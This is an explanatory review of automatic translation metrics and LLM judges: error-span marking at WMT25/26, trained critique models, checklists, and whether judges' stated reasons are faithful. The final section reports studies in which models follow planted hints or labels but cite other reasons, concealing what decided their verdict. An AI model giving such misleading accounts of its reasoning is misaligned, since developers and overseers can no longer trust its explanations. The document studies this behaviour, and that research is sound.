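Lavie and colleagues concluded from WMT25 that metrics fail to locate errors. GemSpanEval had the best average F1, 13.5% over 16 language pairs. In 14 of the pairs, a second set of human annotations was available, and its F1 against the first set averaged about 40%. (The paper prints 47.5%, but its figures for the individual pairs average 40%.)

That average includes some unusually easy cases. For Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, some systems produced the wrong language, dialect or script, and translations into Maasai often contained invented text. Two people can easily agree to mark all of a passage that is entirely wrong, and such passages weigh heavily in a count of characters. Without those four languages, the human F1 averages 27% and GemSpanEval's 10%, which is a smaller but still large gap. Perrella and colleagues add that the same people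 may have produced both sets of annotations, which would make human agreement look better than it is.

Popov and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict in October 2026. They selected 300 English passages from WMT24 and WMT25, each with two Russian translations, and had three professional translators mark each translation under RATE. They used two experts' marks as the gold standard, scored the third expert, less qualified annotators and several metrics against each of the two sets, and averaged the results. All figures are percentages. The last column shows how often each annotator or metric picked the translation with the better MQM score, which the researchers derived from the experts' marks.

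| Annotator or metric | Recall | Precision | F1 | Better translation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| Assessors without translation training | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 68.0 |
| WMT's ESA annotators | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 42.7 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 58.3 |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 24.6 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 58.7 |
| ORBIT, one model | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
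| ORBIT, three models | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 69.3 |

The study produced a metric called ORBIT. Its one-model version gives GPT-5.4 two annotated examples and brief instructions based on RATE. The researchers chose the examples to cover about 85% of the scheme's categories and severities. The other version collects the errors marked by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then has Claude merge them into one report.

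GEMBA-MQM also ran on GPT-5.4, so better models alone don't explain ORBIT's lead. In earlier experiments with GPT-5.2, RATE instructions with short illustrations of each error type reached an F1 of 39.3, and removing the illustrations lowered it to 31.2. Annotated examples helped only if the annotation was good. Using WMT's ESA annotations as examples lowered F1 to 37.0, below the result without annotated examples. With the two carefully chosen examples, the brief instructions reached 45.7. The model apparently learns from the examples how much to mark, so its marks partly reflect the annotators' standards.

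### Why the two findings differ

The most important difference is the gold standard. The experts marked more than five errors per passage in translations that averaged 9.3 out of 10 on RATE's overall score, and more than half of these errors concerned fluency. WMT's annotators found only 12.3% of the experts' errors, although 61.9% of the errors they marked matched the experts'. If the WMT annotations are the gold standard, a metric that finds the same small problems as the experts will seem to produce false alarms.

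ORBIT's results on other WMT data fit this explanation. On a sample of English–Italian translations with ESA annotations, the three-model version found 70.1% of the marked errors, but only 10.5% of its marks matched one. Its F1 was 18.2, compared with 22.6 for a second annotator. On Chinese–English data with the denser MQM annotations, its F1 was 49.9 and a second annotator's was 42.9. These results don't prove that all the extra Italian marks were correct; Italian translators would have to check them.

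The figures for xCOMET-XXL help to separate changes in the test from progress in the metrics. Its F1 for English–Russian was 11.5 in WMT25 and 24.3 in the new study, so the new test was easier for it. Human agreement also rose, from 26.4 to 45.5, and xCOMET-XXL stayed at roughly half the human figure. However, a well-prompted recent model can now reach the human figure on the newer test.

Whether ORBIT performs as well as experts depends on the matching rule. Under MPP, the third expert's F1 falls from 45.5 to about 40, calculated from the changes that Popov and colleagues report. One-model versions of ORBIT based on GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini fall to about 35, about 37 and just under 40. Their recall hardly changes, but their precision drops by 14 to 20 points because their marks extend beyond the experts'. The three-model version shows the same pattern. ORBIT therefore finds roughly the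 right places about as reliably as an expert, but experts mark the exact words better.

Perrella and colleagues also found that people outscored models under MPP, on older test sets where three annotators had marked every translation. For English–German in 2022, two human annotators reached F1 scores of 43.6 and 41.3, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 31.1. For Chinese–English in 2023, the gap was small: people scored 39.8 and 42.1, and Claude scored 40.0. The models were given no annotated examples, so ORBIT's prompts might have narrowed the gap further.

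In an earlier study from 2025, Lorenzo Proietti, Perrella and Roberto Navigli used the same annotations to compare scores instead of marks, and found that metrics consistently matched or beat people. Perrella and colleagues suggest that the results differ because mistakes in the marks can cancel out in the score. If a metric misses a major error but marks a correct phrase as a major error, the MQM score is still right, but a developer who followed the marks would repair the wrong phrase.

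### What disagreement between experts means

An F1 of 45.5 between trained professionals means that more than half of one expert's marks have no counterpart in another's. A developer therefore can't assume that a marked phrase is wrong, even if a professional marked it, or that an unmarked phrase is fine. Popov and colleagues regard agreement between experts as a target for metrics rather than a strict upper limit, and warn that small differences near that level may mean little.

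This also explains how a metric can agree with experts more than they agree with each other. Each expert has habits that others don't share, such as objecting to a certain word order. A metric that mostly marks problems many people would notice can agree fairly well with all of them. Merging the reports of three models probably helps ORBIT for this reason. When Popov and colleagues merged three runs of the same model instead, F1 rose to 50.8, so most of the gain over the one-model version didn't require different models.

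Experts agree more on serious errors. Of the errors that the gold-standard experts had rated in the top two of five severity levels, the third expert found 65.3% and the three-model ORBIT found 82.0%. Experts had more trouble agreeing on severity. When the third expert also had to rate the error at the middle level or higher, the 65.3% fell to 54.0%. Under MQM's formula, a major error labeled as minor deducts only a fifth as many points, so the score can be wrong even when the error is marked in the right place.

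The experts agreed on the better translation about three times out of four, though they agreed on fewer than half of the error marks. ORBIT's three-model version found more of the experts' errors than the third expert did, but it chose the better translation less often (69.3%, against 75.3%). Finding errors and judging overall quality are evidently different skills, so a developer has to test a metric for whichever one the task requires.

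The metrics are also cheaper than human review. Popov and colleagues estimate that having one expert review 10,000 passages costs about $48,900, and having an assessor do it costs about $6,500. The three-model version of ORBIT costs about $1,700, and the one-model version with GPT-5.4 costs about $85. At these prices, a developer could review every output of a system automatically and have experts review only a sample.

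### The 2026 competition

The WMT26 (2026) organisers responded to several of these criticisms when they made error marking the first task. The test covers 21 language pairs, including English to Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian. Human annotators used contrastive ESA, which shows them several translations of the same passage together. An experiment in the ORBIT study suggests that this might improve their marks. Assessors who saw two translations side by side had an F1 of 42.8, compared with 37.7 for those who saw one at a time. But the experts who set the standard had also seen translations side by side, so some of the improvement may come from using the same procedure.

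A modified MPP with pooled errors replaced the character count. WMT26 weights a major error at 1 and a minor one at 0.25. In the Italian example, a metric that marks only "speak Spanish" has a recall of 1/3 under plain MPP. With the weights, the annotator's three errors total 2.25 and recall rises to 1/2.25, or 0.44, because the missed exclamation mark counts for less. A metric that marks an error but gives it the wrong severity still gets only partial credit. Metrics can also report omissions, which have no words in the translation to mark, by giving each passage a single label of none, minor or major.

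The organisers convert marks into scores by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. "I don't speak Spanish!" would get 77.5, which is above "good" on the 2025 annotators' scale, although the competition's own illustration gave it 25%. The formula suits the long passages in the test better than a four-word sentence that gets half its meaning wrong. As an exception, a passage with one major error across its whole length gets 0.

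In the new task of finding error-free passages, WMT26 requires a human score of at least 85 and no marked errors. The organisers grade the yes-or-no answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

where TP and TN are the passages correctly labelled error-free and faulty, and FP and FN are those wrongly given the same two labels. A perfect metric gets 1, and one that guesses at random gets about 0. Accuracy would be misleading here, since a metric that rejected everything would look good if most passages contained errors.

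Converting marks into yes-or-no answers can make a thorough metric reject too much. A single minor mark makes a passage "faulty" even though it still scores 97.5, so if a metric marks five small problems in nearly every good translation, almost nothing will pass. Garland and Berger avoided this by asking their judge for a score alone and choosing a cut-off. The new annotation method made the best cut-off uncertain, so they preferred a prompt whose results stayed fairly stable over a range of cut-offs to one that did better at its best cut-off. A score alone may be enough for a publisher who only wants to know which passages can go out unread, but it doesn't show what to fix in the others.

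Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists the organisers' findings, presented in Budapest in October 2026, under a title ending "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That claim agrees with the results of Guttmann and colleagues, whose small open models matched human rankings of translation systems very well. Earlier evidence on how well open models mark errors was mixed. When Perrella and colleagues regraded the WMT25 entries alongside models of their own choice, the open model Qwen3 235B came first, with an F1 of 22.4. But with ORBIT's one-model prompt, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 39.2, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.7. System rankings average over many passages, so individual marking mistakes can cancel out, and a small model might rank systems well but still be unreliable on any single error.

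### Marking errors in other tasks

Little in this method is specific to written translation. A developer needs a list of error types, a source to check against and some passages that people have marked. Perrella and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which Zdeněk Kasner and colleagues compared people and language models as span annotators. Kasner's team graded the marks with measures first designed to detect propaganda techniques in news articles, so the problem of matching marks also arises in other tasks where people highlight text.

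*Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) applies the method to translated speech and grades marks with WMT25's character rule. The human annotators' labels included "negligible" and "redundancy", which xCOMET doesn't use. The researchers accepted xCOMET's "minor" for negligible errors and its "major" or "critical" for redundancy. A different mapping would have given some of these marks only half credit, changing xCOMET's grade for the same output.

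A mark on translated speech can be correct even though the translation system did nothing wrong, as with the earlier summary based on faulty match data. In WMT26, translation systems received automatic speech transcripts that could contain mistakes, while the human annotators worked from corrected ones. If a transcript had "fifty" where the speaker said "fifteen", an annotator would rightly mark a faithful translation of "fifty" as an error, and the developer would have to improve the speech recogniser.

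## Language-model judges that write out their reasons

An error mark shows where a text goes wrong, but some faults can't be tied to one place. An email, for example, can be too casual for its reader without containing a wrong word. A judge can explain such a fault in prose.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email requesting Friday off, and the chatbot writes "Hey! Can't come in Friday, got a thing. Cheers, Sam". To grade the email, a developer prompts a judge with the user's request, the email, a criterion such as whether the email is formal enough to send to a manager, and a scoring rubric. The rubric describes each score, from 1 for an email that would offend the manager to 5 for one that needs no changes. The judge might reply that "Hey" and "got a thing" are too casual, that the email announces the absence instead of asking for it, and that the score is 2.

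Judges can also compare two texts or rank a list, with or without a reference, and can suggest improvements, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* They found that researchers are careless with criteria. Three teams used judges to grade the fluency of the same set of summaries. One gave no definition, and another made up its own. The third used the original definition but called the bottom of its scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Even a clear definition may not help much, because judges often apply their own interpretation and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. A reason given under "fluency" may therefore be about something else.

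### Reason first or score first

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. If x is the prompt, r the reason and s the score, the probability of a complete answer is

reason first: p(r | x) · p(s | x, r)

score first: p(s | x) · p(r | x, s)

When a judge writes its score first, the reason can only justify a score it has already picked, as in the e-SNLI models that predicted a label before explaining it. A judge that writes "announces the absence instead of asking for it" before scoring can take this into account in the score. It can also ignore what it wrote, so the order doesn't prove that the reason influenced the score. A false reason can also lower the score unfairly. If the judge writes that the email insults the manager, it may deduct points for an insult that isn't there.

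The name of a method doesn't always show whether the judge gives its reasons before or after the score. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ErrEval*, use what they call a chain-of-thought prompt, a term for prompts that make a model reason step by step before answering. But their prompt tells the judge to check the text, assign a score and then justify it. Recent reasoning models also produce a long trace before the visible answer, so a score that comes first in the answer may still depend on reasoning that the developer never sees.

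### Models trained to write diagnoses

In 2023 three teams trained small open models to write critiques. People had written few explanations suitable for training, so all three teams had GPT-4 write them.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, used GPT-4 to create training data for their metric, InstructScore. They gave GPT-4 a correct sentence and specified the number, types and severities of errors to add. GPT-4 returned a paraphrase to serve as the reference, a faulty version, and the location and explanation of each error. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 such examples for each kind of task. InstructScore compares a text with a reference, lists up to five errors and deducts the same points for them as MQM. It writes each error's severity before the explanation, so the explanation can't affect the points for that error.

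Real translation systems make different errors from the planted ones, and the first version of InstructScore often explained them badly. In one case it marked the phrase "whole family loves reading", which occurred in the reference but not in the translation. Xu and colleagues listed ten kinds of failure like this and turned them into simple questions for GPT-4, such as whether the marked phrase occurs in the text or whether the explanation fits the error type. Each error in a report has four fields: type, location, severity and explanation. Some failures make one field wrong, while others, such as calling a correct phrase an error, make all four wrong. If a report on four errors has one failure of each sort, 11 of its 16 fields are correct and it scores 11/16, or 0.69. The team generated several reports for each real translation, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the model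 again on the reports they had kept.

Three people then graded reports on 100 translations in the same way. The reports' average grade rose from 0.773 to 0.879 after the second round of training. But the agreement between InstructScore's scores and human ratings of translations (Kendall's tau) barely changed, from 0.404 to 0.403. A developer who tested only the scores would have concluded that the extra training did nothing, although it removed nearly half of the faults in the explanations.

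Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed *TIGERScore* to work on many tasks without a reference. For training data, they collected outputs from more than 50 systems and added faulty ones written by GPT-4. GPT-4 also wrote the error analyses, and was given the reference for the real outputs. The team discarded about 35% of the data for problems such as error locations that didn't match the text, illogical severities, and explanations that relied on the reference, which the trained metric wouldn't have. They then had GPT-4 check whether the rest was reasonable, which removed about another 15%. For each error, TIGERScore gives a location, a category, an explanation with a suggested revision, and a penalty between 0.5 and 5 points. The score is the sum of the penalties.

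Human experts checked 350 of its analyses and found no problem with 64.3% of the individual explanations. The paper's abstract calls the explanations "70.8% accurate", but that is the share of analyses rated at least 3 out of 5 overall. Only 51% got a 4 or 5. When GPT-4 did a similar check on a smaller sample, it judged 89% of the analyses free of invented or false content. The two checks used different questions, but GPT-4 had also written the training data and may have missed the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

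In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a judge of the same name to apply whatever rubric a user supplies. The team wrote 50 rubrics, and GPT-4 expanded them to 1,000 and wrote 20,000 matching instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote responses meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, along with feedback explaining that score. The judge learned to write its feedback before its score, even though GPT-4 had written the training feedback to fit a score that was already fixed. The intended scores were also open to dispute, since GPT-4's own grades had a correlation of only about 0.74 with them when it later graded such responses without knowing the intended scores.

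Crowd workers preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. Kim and colleagues suspect that training a model only to evaluate makes it more likely to find fault.

These specialised models don't necessarily do well on new tasks. Fu and colleagues tested InstructScore, TIGERScore and a successor to Prometheus on machine-written reading-comprehension questions. Their average correlations with human ratings were 0.18, 0.15 and 0.15. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, a general-purpose model given an ordinary prompt, reached 0.24.

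### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Newer judges learn to reason without imitating anyone's explanations. In reinforcement learning, the judge generates its own reasoning and a verdict, receives a reward if the verdict is right, and becomes more likely to produce whatever earned the reward. In its simplest form, training maximises

E[ R(v, v*) ]

where v is the judge's verdict, v* the correct one, R the reward, and the average runs over the reasoning and verdicts that the judge generates. The reasoning doesn't appear in R. If a judge picks the better of two emails because it miscounted their words, the reward reinforces the miscount along with the verdict. Training of this kind selects reasoning that leads to correct verdicts, which is not quite the same as correct reasoning.

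*JudgeLRM* (2025) uses such a reward. It prompts the judge to reason step by step about two assistants' answers, then give each a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The final answer contains only the two scores, so a developer who wants reasons has to read the reasoning trace.

The reward can also discourage known biases. Judges that compare two texts may favour whichever comes first. *J1* (2025) adds rewards for consistency to counter this. It also trains a judge that scores one text at a time, so order can't affect the score.

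*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge to write and run short programs while it reasons. If the user asked for an email of under 100 words, the judge can count the words with a program instead of estimating the length. The judge outperformed strong reasoning judges by up to 6.4% when scoring single texts and 7.7% when comparing pairs. A program's result is also an unusually good reason for a score, because a developer can check it by running the program again.

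### Scores from checklists

A single score for several qualities hides how much each one counted. A checklist avoids this by asking separate yes-or-no questions and combining the answers with fixed weights:

score = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where aᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and wᵢ is the weight of question i. A checklist for Sam's email might look like this:

| Question | Weight | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
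| Does it say which day? | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Does it ask for the day off instead of announcing it? | 3 | no | 0 |
| Is it free of slang? | 2 | no | 0 |
| Is it under 100 words? | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Does it end with the sender's name? | 1 | yes | 1 |

The total is 5/10, or 0.50. Each "no" lowers the score by a known amount. Removing the slang would raise it to 0.70, and asking properly would raise it to 0.80. The answers fully explain the score, but a language model may still have answered "no" for a bad reason.

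Somebody also has to choose the questions and weights. If the developer added "Is the tone professional?" with a weight of 2, the judge would presumably answer "no" because of the same slang, and the score for the unchanged email would fall to 5/12, or 0.42.

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, estimate the weights from human ratings. Their system has a language model propose criteria and rubrics for a task, and can add existing metrics from a bank of 48. It keeps the 30 that seem most relevant, runs them on texts that people have rated, and standardises the results. The criteria can have graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Partial least squares, a form of regression suited to many overlapping measures and few ratings, then finds the weights w that maximise

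cov(Xw, y)², with ‖w‖ = 1

where X holds the metrics' scores and y the human ratings. The solution is simple: each metric's weight is proportional to its own covariance with the ratings. If two criteria have covariances of 0.4 and 0.3, their weights are 0.8 and 0.6. The system keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits them again, and drops any generated criterion whose weight is negative. Finally it reports each metric's share of the total.

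This method doesn't prevent double counting. In the example, the first criterion has 57% of the total weight. If the language model had generated it twice in different words, the two copies together would have 73%. Before treating the percentages as a measure of what users value, a developer should check whether several criteria measure the same thing.

With the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics agreed with people better than a single judge prompt did on all five tasks in the main test. For product descriptions, Kendall's tau was 0.382, against 0.272 for the single prompt. (The paper gives the improvement as 33.4%, but these figures imply 40%.) For chatbot helpfulness, the gain was only 0.008. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, AutoMetrics did worse than the single prompt on travel plans, at −0.034 against 0.199. The travel data had only 37 training examples, and Ryan and colleagues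 find that performance levels off at about 80 examples.

Small samples also affect the reasons. In a test on an airline assistant, two of the five metrics the system first selected had negative weights, although it had designed them to reward good work. All the training data came from 25 tasks, and Ryan and colleagues suspect that the metrics had begun to pick up peculiarities of those tasks. They recommend that people who know the field review the criteria. They also found that metrics built with one language model work less well with another, so a developer who upgrades the judge should re-estimate the weights.

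### The Eval4NLP 2023 competition

Two years after its competition on word attributions, the Eval4NLP workshop held one on prompting. Leiter, Opitz and colleagues (2023) report the results in *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models*. Teams had to build metrics for translation and summarisation from six open models, without using references or training the models further. The organisers took the test texts from Wikipedia articles created after 15 July 2023, so that the models were less likely to have seen them.

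The winning translation metric produced no written reasons. It prompted a model of 13 billion parameters to translate the source and measured the probability the model assigned to the translation being evaluated, averaged over several prompts. Its agreement with human ratings for German was 0.491 (Kendall's tau), compared with 0.492 for a GPT-4 judge that the organisers ran for comparison. The organisers suspect that these models were better at translating than at rating text in other languages.

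For summaries, the best metric among the small models combined separate prompts for relevance, factuality and readability, and scored 0.633. The runner-up, at 0.615, used one short prompt asking about the summary's syntax. The human ratings also covered facts and relevance, so this model's "syntax" ratings probably reflected much more than syntax, and an explanation based on the label alone would have misled a developer.

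Teams could submit explanations too, but only two did. Two annotators each compared the two systems' explanations for 50 summaries and agreed on the better one in 56% of cases. Each annotator preferred each system about half the time, so they would have agreed in about half of the cases by chance. The comparison therefore shows little about which system explained its scores better.

### Whether writing reasons makes scores more accurate

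Chehbouni and colleagues cite four studies in which judges agreed better with people after writing out their reasoning, but none tested whether the reasons were faithful. Kim and colleagues also report a large benefit. When they trained the smaller version of Prometheus on scores without feedback, its correlation with the intended scores fell from 0.860 to 0.668. However, GPT-4 had written both the feedback and the test responses, so the feedback may have helped mainly by training the model to match GPT-4's standards. On a set of questions from another source, the correlation fell much less, from 0.457 to 0.413, and the reference scores there also came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

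By contrast, the competition's winning translation metric wrote no reasons, and InstructScore's explanations improved while its scores stayed the same. These cases show that a metric can score well without writing reasons and that improving its reasons doesn't necessarily improve its scores. They don't show that reasons are useless for scoring.

Experiments with ErrEval help separate the effect of writing out reasons from the effect of the information in them. Fu and colleagues took 300 machine-generated questions, each based on a passage and an intended answer. People labelled the errors in them, such as when the passage can't answer the question. Including these labels in the judge's prompt improved its agreement with human ratings by 56.6% on average across seven qualities. For LLaMA-3, the average correlation on these items rose from 0.293 to 0.504. The judge wrote a justification both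 with and without the labels, so the improvement came from the labels.

People can't label every question, so Fu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the errors. They started with 1,800 examples written by a language model, then kept adding machine-generated questions, including those the classifier was confident about and some uncertain ones that people had checked. With the classifier's predictions, LLaMA-3 reached 0.462 on the 300 items, achieving most of the gain it had with human labels. The gains were smaller on the full set of 3,000 questions, particularly for stronger judges. The table gives average correlations with human ratings.

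| Judge | Without error labels | With predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.238 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.341 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.331 | 0.346 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.370 | 0.409 |

The labels mainly made the judge less lenient. Without them, LLaMA-3 gave the top score to 93.5% of the questions that people had marked down for not fitting the intended answer, and this fell to a still high 81.3% when the labels were added. The labels can also mislead the judge. In one case, the classifier wrongly reported a factual error in a sound question, and LLaMA-3 lowered the question's score. In another, a false label did not mislead LLaMA-3. Labels rarely changed correct scores overall, as 97.6% of the scores that had been right without labels stayed the same.

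These results suggest that reasoning improves a score when it supplies something the judge would otherwise have missed, such as an error or an exact word count, but adds little when it only describes an overall impression. GPT-4o may have gained less than LLaMA-3 because it had already detected many of the errors.

### Vague praise, invented errors and contradictions

Many explanations in the 2023 competition resembled "The summary has a good coherence and fluency", which could describe almost any summary. A developer can test for this by attaching the explanation to a different text. If it fits just as well, it contains no information about the first one. A better explanation from the same competition, for a summary that repeated "Wimble is the son of Wimble" over and over, mentioned the repeated name and the absence of anything about Wimble's life, which a reader can confirm at a glance.

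Invented errors are harder to notice because they look specific. Jiang and colleagues tested for them by running TIGERScore on the human references, which should contain few errors or none. The larger version gave a perfect score to 94.5% of the reference answers in long-form question answering, but to only 25% of the solutions to school mathematics problems and 21% of the translations. Human translations contain some real errors, and most of the deductions on translations were small. But the mathematics solutions were presumably correct, so the errors reported in them were probably invented, and every deduction was at least two points. TIGERScore runs on Llama 2, a model from 2023, so these rates don't apply to current judges, but a developer can repeat the test on any judge, using texts known to be good.

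A fluent argument can also hide a bad inference. In one example from the ErrEval study, a passage states that the 400 richest Americans own more than the poorer half of the country combined. The generated question was "How many percent of Americans are not rich?", with "400" as the intended answer. People gave it the lowest score for answerability. LLaMA-3 rated it answerable and inferred a percentage of people who aren't rich from the wealth comparison, though the passage doesn't support that inference. When LLaMA-3 was given the label "Information Not Mentioned", it correctly explained that the passage lacks this figure and lowered the score to 1.

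Reasons may also contradict the labels or score they accompany. In one example from InstructScore's training data, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a major grammar error. GPT-4 replaced "overwhelming the reader" with "making the reader bored", which is grammatical, and explained that the change altered the meaning. The error was still labeled as grammar, so a developer who counted errors by type would look for the wrong fault.

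Adding up penalties makes the score consistent with the list of errors, but the total may not reflect how serious the errors are. Under TIGERScore's rules, a one-line answer that is completely wrong may count as a single error and lose 5 points, while a good long answer with eight slips of 1 point each loses 8. The worse answer would then score higher, even if every reason in both lists were correct. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

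## Whether a judge's stated reasons are its actual reasons

A judge's written reason, like any other explanation, can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a judge compares two emails asking for a day off and prefers the second because it is longer, but explains that it is more polite. If the second email is also more polite, a reader can't tell from the explanation that the judge chose it for its length.

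Checking that a judge's stated reason supports its verdict won't reveal whether that reason produced the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt that has a second model decide whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict. A judge that chose the second email because it was "more polite" would pass this check, even if something else determined its choice. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which examines judges of recorded speech, warns that a reason can agree with the verdict without naming the cue that changed it.

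Researchers have to change something and rerun the judge to learn what a verdict depends on. Deletion tests remove text, and *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) used them on scores for teaching quality. It found that SHAP's selection of important sentences was much more faithful than the reasons language models wrote. But deletion damages the text, so most tests of judges leave the text intact and change something around it.

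### Changing something that should not matter

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They followed the texts with made-up labels, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)", and then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when its label was 2025 and the other's was 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer only 42 times. Neither model mentioned a label in its reasons, and both wrote instead about qualities such as clarity and completeness.

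This kind of cue test comes from research on chains of thought. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Models often followed the hint but gave other reasons for their answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

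In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reviews both studies and reports a similar test of 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Developers with access to a judge's trace should therefore read it as well as the explanation.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows some of their results. "Shift" is the percentage-point difference in how often the judge chose the first text under the two arrangements of labels.

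| Judge | Texts | Label | Shift | Reasons that mention the label | Minimum for an honest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | factual answers | date | 30 | 0% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-27B | factual answers | date | 37 | 46% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | factual answers | date | 32 | 57% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | stories | date | 71 | 0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | stories | education | 74 | 13% | 37% |
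| Gemma-3-27B | factual answers | ethnicity | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | factual answers | ethnicity | −3 | 46% | 1.5% |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the shift. A shift of 30 points over 100 pairs means that at least 30 pairs got opposite verdicts under the two arrangements. In each of those pairs, the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts. The label therefore decided at least 30 of the 200 verdicts, so if the judge's reasons always mentioned the label when it decided the verdict, at least 15% of them would mention it.

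GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku clearly fall short of this minimum. Gemma and Qwen exceed it for dates, so their explanations may have disclosed that influence, although the totals don't show whether they mentioned the date in the cases where it affected their choice. Their results for ethnicity suggest that a mention doesn't always indicate influence, since both often mentioned the label but their choices hardly changed, unless shifts in opposite directions cancelled out.

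Judges also mentioned the labels less often in their reasons for stories (2% on average) than for factual answers (10%), even though the average shift was larger for stories (23 points against 18). Perhaps any choice between two stories is easier to justify. All these judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, so a developer should repeat the test on the judge they plan to use.

A cue test can only find influences that somebody thought to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search. A language model suggests possible influences, the system varies each one in the input, and statistical tests pick out those that affect the tested model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. Across three decision tasks, the system rediscovered known gender and race biases in hiring and found new ones, including one related to how formal the writing was.

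### Labels on summaries of equal quality

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran a larger set of cue tests on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a new collection of 1,000 summaries. In most of the experiments, a judge compared two paraphrased summaries by the same language model. Two people checked 100 of the comparisons. One found no clear winner in 94 of them, and the other found none in 92.

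The judges saw labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software that extracts sentences from the source. There were five conditions:

- **Hidden:** no labels.
- **True:** the labels that the study treated as correct.
- **Swapped:** the same labels the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** labels that look credible but carry no information.
- **Revealed later:** swapped labels first, then the true ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

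Each model judged with three prompts. The plain prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The criterion-guided prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first. The evidence-first prompt, called Proof-Before-Preference, had the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations, which it could not edit later. The judge then gave scores from 0 to 5 based only on those notes, and the total decided the verdict.

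The table shows how many verdicts changed after the true labels replaced the swapped ones.

| Judge | Plain | Criterion-guided | Evidence-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

The plain and criterion-guided judges changed their verdicts although the summaries stayed the same, so they were clearly unreliable here. It is less clear that they were following the labels. With the plain prompt, Mistral-7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 comparisons under the true labels and in all 1,000 under the swapped ones, so if only the labels mattered, revealing the true ones should have changed nothing. Mistral may have changed its verdicts because the new labels showed that the earlier ones were wrong. Asking the judge to reconsider, without giving it new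 labels, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

A preference for ties may also explain the evidence-first result more simply than better reasoning does. With labels hidden, evidence-first judges answered "Tie" in 82 to 94% of comparisons, while plain judges never did, although their prompt allowed it. A tie was usually the right answer for these summaries, but a judge that called every comparison a tie would get a perfect 0% in the table. Before adopting the method, a developer should also try it on pairs with a clear winner.

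Fixing the evidence also doesn't guarantee that it is unbiased. The labels are in the prompt while the judge writes its notes, so a label can influence which passages it quotes. When a cue is just a label, hiding it is safer. A developer can't hide the length or tone of a text, so Tapwal and colleagues tested those separately by padding one summary with redundant text or rewriting it to sound more confident without changing its facts.

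To see whether the altered summary gained, they compared each judge's verdicts with its verdicts when labels were hidden, and calculated

anchoring = T / (T + A + E)

where T is the increase in verdicts for the altered summary, A the increase in verdicts for the other one, and E the increase in ties. Decreases count as zero.

| Prompt | Anchoring, padded text | Anchoring, confident text | Increase in verdicts for the altered summary |
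|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.35–0.70 | 0.35–0.65 | 4–11 points |
| Criterion-guided | 0.90–0.97 | 0.90–0.96 | 8–14 points |
| Evidence-first | 0.00–0.18 | 0.00–0.15 | 0–2 points |

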